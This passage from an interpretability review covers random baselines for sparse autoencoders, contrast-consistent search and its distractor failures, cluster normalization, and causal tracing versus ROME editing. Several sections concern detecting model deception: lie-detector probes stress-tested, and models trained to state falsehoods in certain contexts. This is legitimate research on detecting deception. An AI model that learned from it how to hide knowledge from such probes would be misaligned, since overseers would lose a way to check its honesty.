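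In the simpler version, all features fired equally often, so rarity does not explain the results. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any feature it learned. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But on real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its frozen baselines remained competitive. Heap and colleagues had found near-perfect recovery in their own artificial data with a well-chosen sparsity penalty, but with only 512 features in 256 dimensions, their problem was much easier.

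Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider language-model benchmarks too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. Their artificial benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, adds correlated and hierarchical features and reproduces the gap between good reconstruction and good features. They regard it as a lower bound, since a design that fails when the true features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies baselines to the benchmarks themselves. Its test set includes SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled decoder directions, and an "oracle" that has the true features built in. A useful benchmark should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

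### The dead salmon and explanations as estimates

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal tracked the emotional content. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out significant by chance.

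*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs, searches for the circuits behind a behaviour, and some causal methods produced plausible explanations for random neural networks. The paper adds a small demonstration with a version of BERT, an older language model, in which every weight is random. The researchers extracted activations for 300 film-review sentences and looked for components that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several did at the usual 5% threshold, and a probe also did better than chance. The researchers say the correlations would probably disappear after correcting for multiple tests. They argue that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomized network.

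Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher declares which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn at random from the declared set and D measures the disagreement. For a probe, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D is the classification error. Because the researcher sees only a finite sample, the estimate needs a measure of uncertainty, and its error should be compared with that of the same method on explicit alternatives such as random weights, a randomized single block of layers, or a partly trained model.

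A random baseline does not solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. On the artificial SAE data, four designs reproduced about the same share of the variance but disagreed greatly about the features. More data of the same kind would not settle which dictionary is right if reconstruction is the only criterion. The paper recommends that researchers in this position report all the equally good explanations instead of picking one. In reply to the objection that better methods will fix these failures without new statistics, it argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, have been statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

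The paper also argues that such tests take little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 (the smallest possible is 1/21) and several of the alternatives take about one pass through the network. That underestimates the compute for SAEs, because each random copy needs its own SAE. Heap and colleagues used about 70 GPU-hours per version on their largest model, so 20 random copies would take about 1,400 GPU-hours.

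### What a pipeline would have found

The gap between 2018 and 2025 makes the check seem slower to reach SAEs than it was. The best-known early papers on SAEs for language models date from 2023, and Bricken and colleagues included a random-weights check in theirs. By the sorting rule this was an adapted check, since Adebayo and colleagues had published it for saliency maps. An image's saliency map can be compared directly with the map for the same image on the random network. SAE features can't be matched this way, because the researcher must train a second SAE on the random network, and its features need not correspond to those of the first. Researchers can therefore compare only summary scores. By 2025 the basic procedure was already public for SAEs, so Heap and colleagues were running a routine check on models where it had not been tried at that scale.

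An automated pipeline told in 2024 to randomize one of the larger Pythia models and repeat the analysis would very likely have found that the interpretability scores of the trained and randomized models overlap. Several ordinary choices could have hidden the problem. Using a small model to save money would have shown a wider gap, and the full set of experiments took about 5 GPU-hours on the smallest model and 350 on the largest. A pipeline that counted any difference as a pass would have passed because the random model predicts text worse, which has nothing to do with the SAE. The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random models with weight statistics matched to the trained model resembled it more than the step-0 version did.

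The pipeline would also have struggled to interpret a failed check. If SAEs score the same on trained and random networks, either the SAEs or the score could be useless. Heap and colleagues could tell these apart only after they suspected that the random networks' features were simple and devised an entropy measure to test this. That measure was a new falsification test, as was the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues built the latter after noticing that an SAE's reconstruction had nearly stopped improving after 5% of training, while most of its feature directions had barely moved. An instruction to randomize the language model would not have led to this test, because the test leaves the language model unchanged.

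## Distractor features and contrast-consistent search

Comparing a method with a random baseline can show that a good score is easy to get, but not that the method is detecting something other than what its designers intended. Researchers found both problems in contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for identifying a language model's knowledge without relying on its output.

A language model can write something false even when its activations contain the right answer. A probe trained on statements that people have labeled true or false would learn what the labelers believe, which may differ from what the model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. It searches the activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth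 values, as logic requires.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher takes a set of yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one twice, once ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and once in "No" (x⁻). For movie reviews, the endings are "positive" and "negative". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activation φ at the last token of each.

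The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one text is true. To remove the effect of the ending, the researcher computes the mean activation of all the x⁺ texts (μ⁺) and of all the x⁻ texts (μ⁻) and subtracts each from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A linear probe then converts each normalized activation into a number p(x) between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that text x is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

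L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The losses do not determine whether "above 0.5" means yes or no. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the test labels and kept the better one, so reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

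Burns and colleagues argued that CCS finds truth because few other features of a language model are likely to be consistent in this way. On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The direct answers of UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noted that correct answers in the same position affected models similarly, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers.

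### What the baselines showed

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored CCS probes with random, untrained weights. He described their accuracy as "very high", and trained probes beat them, but not by a huge margin. The random probes' accuracy is high partly because the scoring keeps the better of the two ways to map a probe's output to true and false, which raises even an uninformative probe above 50%. Roger recommended that future work compare CCS with random probes instead of random guessing.

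He also trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the sequence. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first probe's direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%. Many directions therefore predicted the answers well, and CCS had found one of them.

On held-out data, Roger's trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input, although their accuracy was good. The constant probe's loss is 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, the lowest that a constant output can reach.

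Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, was another simple baseline. Burns and colleagues had applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and took its good performance as evidence that truth is a prominent feature. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, concluded from the same comparison that the new losses in CCS added little once a researcher had the contrast pairs. PCA averaged 69.2% accuracy and a related method that looks for a two-peaked direction averaged 69.8%, which are 97% and 98% of the 71.2% average for CCS. Another version of the paper reports 70.1% and 70.2%, which makes the gap smaller.

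Emmons also explained why the methods agree. Let X and Y be the positions of the two normalized activations along some direction. Normalization makes both averages zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favours much the same directions as CCS, even though it doesn't use the CCS losses.

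These checks were routine or nearly so. The original paper already included the PCA comparison, and a probe with random weights is an obvious baseline for a trained one. A reviewer could think of either without suspecting anything about what CCS might be finding. The checks showed that the losses contributed little to the accuracy, but they didn't test what that accuracy meant, because the researchers scored all the methods against the same true answers on the same datasets.

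### What else satisfies the losses

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) asked whether something other than knowledge could satisfy the CCS losses. In a forum post about the paper, *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, they say they had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS recovered with what a model claimed.

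Their Theorem 1 concerns any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question starts with "What". The probe defined by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its final answer to each question q is h(q).

Suppose a movie review is positive, and a researcher has added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in its contrast pair. Other reviews get "Shed" instead. Let h be 0 for "Banana" and 1 for "Shed".

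| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the sentiment of the review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the added word, as in Theorem 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outputs 1 for any text ending in "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sentiment probe and the added-word probe have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer sentiment.

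Theorem 2 extends this to imperfect probes. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, replacing each output with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues considered this bias unmotivated and used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives both pairs of outputs the same total loss. With this version, a probe's answers to any chosen set of questions can be reversed without changing its loss, so it can be turned into a classifier for any feature.

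The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. A commenter on the forum post raised a related objection, illustrated in the last row of the table. A probe that only detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a pair and has a high loss, so it was unclear how CCS could learn the added word.

One of the researchers answered that the probe learns a combination of the added word and the ending. It outputs 1 for "positive … Shed" and "negative … Banana", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this if the model's activations have a separate direction for the combination. Normalization does not remove that direction because half of the texts ending in "positive" have "Banana" and half have "Shed", so the combination already averages out within each group. The sentiment probe also uses a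 combination, of the review's sentiment and the ending, so a normalization that removed all such combinations would remove the intended answer too. The researcher said that visualizations not included in the paper supported this account, but that it was speculation that models do this more generally.

### The four experiments

Farquhar and colleagues added distractors to prompts to see which features the methods find in practice. They measured accuracy against both the correct answer and the distractor. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means (which sorts the activations into two clusters) with 50 random seeds each. For CCS, the seeds differ only in the probe's starting weights. The main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

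The team added "Banana" to a random half of a set of IMDb movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Without the added words, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS probes split into groups, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the sentiment labels still did well, so the information about sentiment remained.

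The outcome depended on which feature was more prominent. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts sorted by topic, the correct answer varied more strongly in the activations than the added word did, so PCA and k-means still found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the added word. The distractor had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, although some CCS probes still learned it.

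Real datasets are unlikely to have "Banana" at the end of half their texts, so the second experiment used an explicit opinion instead. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" was added to each review at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly, and the CCS probes no longer split into groups. The same happened at the other Chinchilla layers the team tried. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

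This result does not show that the probes detect Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion is implicit. She sorts DBpedia texts by topic, and the prompt includes three worked examples and explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "Company" even when it is correct. The prompt does not include her answer for the final text, so the probe cannot simply match words. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they performed well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate throughout.

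The fourth experiment tested prompt wording, with no planted distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that exploit common misconceptions, to compare a plain prompt with one telling the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A third version attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the two longer prompts gave better accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not matter to a method that detects knowledge. This is weaker evidence than the Alice experiments that the methods detect something other than knowledge, since the longer prompts may simply make the model's own judgment easier to detect.

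On the unmodified reviews, CCS's answers agreed with the true ones. The experiments show that this success depended on truth being the most prominent feature that survives normalization, which a researcher cannot check when the right answers are unknown. They don't show that CCS found the wrong feature in the original study.

Burns had anticipated that CCS might find other truth-like features, but expected them to be few enough to examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. The disagreement remains unresolved. When the team looked for a case of CCS finding the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. In the forum post,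 they gave a probability above 95% that CCS won't directly help in implementing alignment strategies, and about 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't.

### Why no existing check would have led to these tests

Checks on the standard datasets could not have found an error in CCS, because its accuracy there was real. The failure appeared only on data built to provoke it.

The checks available in 2023 would have missed CCS picking up a distractor, for different reasons. Shuffling the training labels is impossible because CCS has none. CCS would pass a test-label shuffle because its accuracy would fall to about chance. A random network would show whether the accuracy depends on the language model's training, but not which feature of a trained model CCS picks up when two are available. Comparing CCS with random probes and PCA shows how much its losses add, but PCA tends to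 pick up the same distractors. Matching for a confounder works only once someone has identified it.

Farquhar and colleagues devised their tests by reading the losses and asking what else would make them small. The tests then took little work, since the proof of Theorem 1 is two lines of algebra and adding a word to a prompt is easy. Others had raised related concerns earlier. Burns and colleagues had recognized one rival feature, the ending of the text, and introduced normalization to remove it. Huben had suggested in 2022 that role-playing models might contain many truth-like features. In another field, Locatello and colleagues had shown in 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot identify certain intended features of data without further assumptions or supervision. But none of this work gave reviewers a procedure they could run on CCS.

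Under the sorting rule, the distractor experiments counted as new falsification tests in 2023. An automated pipeline could now run the random-word version on any probe trained on contrast pairs, because the words don't have to relate to the subject.

### Cluster normalization

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, used the distractor tests to develop a repair. They average the two activations in each pair and cluster the averages. Averaging blurs the difference between the two endings, so the clusters reflect features that both texts share, such as the added word. They then normalize within each cluster, again handling the x⁺ and x⁻ texts separately.

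In the "Banana" cluster, the added word is always the same, so the combination of word and ending depends only on the ending, and subtracting the cluster's own means removes that combination. Review sentiment still varies within the cluster, so the combination of sentiment and ending survives. This works without knowing in advance what the distractor is, as long as it is prominent enough to form clusters.

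The table gives average accuracy against the correct answers for Mistral-7B, the main model in the study. The last column is for a probe trained on the labels.

| Prompts | Method | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's explicit opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
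| Alice's explicit opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Plain question prompt | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Plain question prompt | PCA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Literal prompt | CCS | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Literal prompt | PCA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Professor prompt | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Professor prompt | PCA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The repair largely fixed the random-word failure, though both methods remained well below the probe trained on labels. When the distractor was Alice's opinion, the repair also helped CCS but barely changed PCA. The researchers applied the standard normalization to the test data, so the gains came from a better probe direction, not from adjusting the test set.

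Clustering did not remove the effect of prompt wording. The last six rows use CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, and for each wording the accuracy is almost the same with and without clustering. The probe trained on labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so a supervised probe could find the correct answers equally well whatever the wording, while the wording affected how well the unsupervised methods found them. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method does not separate what the model knows from what a character it simulates knows.

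The repair assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. If the clusters happened to separate positive reviews from negative ones, sentiment would be constant within each cluster, and the normalization would remove the feature the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues report that the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

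Their replications also weaken some of the 2023 findings. When Alice gave an opinion, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B fell to chance accuracy on sentiment, but only a few tracked her opinion. Probes on other models tracked it more often, though less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The implicit-opinion result did not replicate on any of the three models tested in the replications, and CCS stayed accurate with either normalization.

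Some evidence on simulated knowledge is more encouraging for unsupervised probes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to output something other than the truth in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including some with unsupervised losses, generalized from the contexts where the models were truthful to those where they were not. A probe can therefore read knowledge from a model even when the model writes something else. However, these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so their representations may not resemble how a model represents someone else's beliefs in ordinary use.

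### Distractors in later probing work

Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the CCS objective as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, and obtained similar performance. Their version is easier to analyze, but the objection of Theorem 1 still applies because a distractor can be as consistent as the truth. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal applied a variant of CCS to matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences and included a control dataset.

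The original experiments also used equal numbers of each answer. The forum post *Ground Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* pointed out in 2023 that the method might depend on this balance, in which case it would not be fully unsupervised, because a researcher needs to know the answers to balance them.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods for both weaknesses. These included CCS, PCA, prompting methods that reuse the model's own guesses as examples, and probes trained on easy labeled questions in the hope that they would also work on hard ones. In one dataset, each school math problem had a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two at random and added a distractor by having a character agree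 with it, adding extra punctuation, or changing its tense. Accuracy fell most for the most prominent distractors.

They also used data that already contained two features. In one set, political statements had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by leaning. No method performed reliably, and combining several methods helped only partly. Adding a distractor was by then a routine check for CCS and PCA, and an adapted one for the prompting methods and the probes trained on easy questions.

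A distractor test can show that a method favors prominent features, but it cannot make a faint feature easier to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a different method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used it to judge which of two poems was better, after secretly defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected poem quality with the sun.

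Training on labels does not solve the problem either. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes for truth, deception or lying. They suspected that the training data for these probes had mixed up truth with other properties, and built a dataset for each of three suspicions in which the true answer and the suspected property pointed in opposite directions:

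- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model finds a false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt does not tell it to state that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it.

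Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers also trained a new probe, which passed all three. They trained it on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, which partly explains why it passed the compliance test. Its success on the likelihood and persona tests is better evidence that it generalizes, although the same team designed the probe and chose the tests.

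## Comparing localization with editing

Causal tracing locates the parts of a language model that matter for recalling a fact. Unlike the method in the distractor experiments, which picked up the wrong feature, it may well measure what it is meant to. But many researchers also took it to show which part of a model to change in order to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no connection between the parts causal tracing identified and the parts where editing worked.

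### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They started with prompts that a model completes with a fact, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the activations and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
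2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of an activation is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

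IE = P(answer | noise, activation restored) − P(answer | noise).

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the lost probability. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries information about the fact.

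Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activation at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. They expected the strong effects they found in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but the effect in the middle layers at the subject was new. It came mostly from the MLPs, whose average effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

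Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored facts about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

### How ROME edits a fact

To test this account, the researchers built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that maps a key, which identifies the subject, to a value, which holds what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

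1. Compute the key k\*, which is the average input to W at the subject's last token when the subject follows various short random texts.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, so the edited matrix returns the new value for this subject. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that W usually receives. The update uses C to disturb other memories as little as possible.

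Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. Across 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely in 75.4% of prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures.

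They also ran ROME at each combination of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best at layer 18, close to the location they had found by tracing. They took the match as evidence for their account of where and how the model stores facts.

Many readers concluded that a model stores a fact where tracing finds the largest effect, and that edits should be made there. ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, based on averaged tracing results. MEMIT, a successor that spreads an edit over several layers, uses roughly layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, also based on averaged tracing. Meng and colleagues themselves had conjectured more loosely that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

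### What Hase and colleagues measured

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Such averages can peak at similar layers even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it, so Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact.

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score,

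(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. For the tracing effect at a layer, they restored five adjacent MLP layers together, took the largest effect across the prompt's tokens, and expressed it as a fraction of the lost probability.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and near zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added about 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

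The rewrite score makes this result look more decisive than it is. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so failures there must account for most of the variance that the layer explains. An edit at layer 28 presumably comes too late for attention to carry the new fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variance for tracing to explain. The score on reworded prompts is a better test because it varies more within each layer. For that score, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, tracing alone 0.1%, and both together 30.3%. Tracing adds more here than it does for the rewrite score, but still only 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers averaged the rewrite score with the scores for reworded prompts and similar subjects, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at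 most layers.

The result held when they changed the setup:

- They repeated the experiment on zsRE, a dataset of questions, and on GPT-2 XL.
- They replaced causal tracing with a method that sets activations to zero and measures the damage.
- They restored ten layers at a time instead of five, and looked only at the subject's last token.
- They kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the other facts were too spread out to locate. The layer explained 92.7% of the variance in this group, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

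### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a false fact differs from causal tracing in several ways, any of which could have hidden a connection between tracing results and editing success. For example, tracing adds noise to the subject and measures the return of the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore wrote four new editing problems that more closely resemble tracing. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. The table gives the largest gain in explained variance across these four methods from adding tracing results to the choice of layer.

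| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model answer as it did in the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

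Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the closest to causal tracing and gave the strongest positive relationship between localization and editing. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. The result for fact erasure is the most surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact would seem most useful for removing it.

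In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing describes where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, but it does not show which layer to edit. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Many layers could then store a given fact, although only some do. They left this hypothesis for others to test. They also credit tracing with correctly indicating, on average, that edits should be made at the subject's last token. Their experiments cover short English prompts, two models and edits to MLPs.

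### Would a pipeline have run this comparison?

Under the sorting rule, the comparison was a new falsification test in 2023. Both tools were already public, and the experiment took little compute. On one GPU, editing all the facts with one method took about eight hours and tracing them took about twelve. The missing idea was that "the model stores it here" and "edit it here" are separate claims, and that the second could be false even if the first was true.

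A pipeline instructed to test every practical inference in a paper would easily have found this one, since the 2022 paper is organized around it. But the pipeline might have marked the inference as already tested, because Meng and colleagues had run ROME at every layer and reported a match with tracing. Their sweep was a fair test of whether one range of layers works well for facts on average, but it did not test whether a fact's own trace predicts the best place to edit that fact. The pipeline could not have learned from its instruction that these are different questions.

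A more specific instruction could have worked without any suspicion about tracing. The pipeline would be told to test each inference on individual cases and to compare the recommended action with a fixed choice that ignores the localization. Most of this instruction comes from Hase and colleagues' criticism of the common practice of validating a localization by editing the located component. A successful edit does not show that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, that the component is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit. A pipeline can now check these points routinely for any paper that locates a component and then intervenes on it. The same checks apply to SAE features, since a feature that fires selectively on a concept may not be a good one for steering the model.

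The pipeline would still have needed help interpreting the result. A near-zero correlation could mean that tracing is inaccurate, that ROME can force a fact in almost anywhere, or that the score has no room to vary. The four reformulated problems helped narrow these down. For example, fact erasure and fact amplification gave similar results, so it did not matter whether the edit raised or lowered the answer's probability. Designing those problems required a hypothesis about how tracing differs from editing.

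### Later work on choosing layers

Some researchers responded by measuring edit success directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites Hase and colleagues as a reason to try ROME across the layers of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models also found that the choice of layer predicts edit success better than tracing does, and it proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

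Others still select layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edited the block of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. Such a block may work well on average, but a trace is unreliable for choosing a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which the layer identified by tracing changes with the prompt's wording. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording.

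Several results from 2026 favour tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Editing the layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalization, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers, but did slightly worse at leaving closely related knowledge unchanged. The last three layers are a weak baseline, since edits to GPT-J failed at the final layer, and a fixed block of middle layers would have been harder to beat.

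*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the relationship between localization and editing can depend heavily on the model. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. In LLaDA, one such model, tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, another, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localization techniques agreed with tracing on both models, so inaccurate tracing probably does not explain the low correlation in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was computed across layers rather than individual facts.

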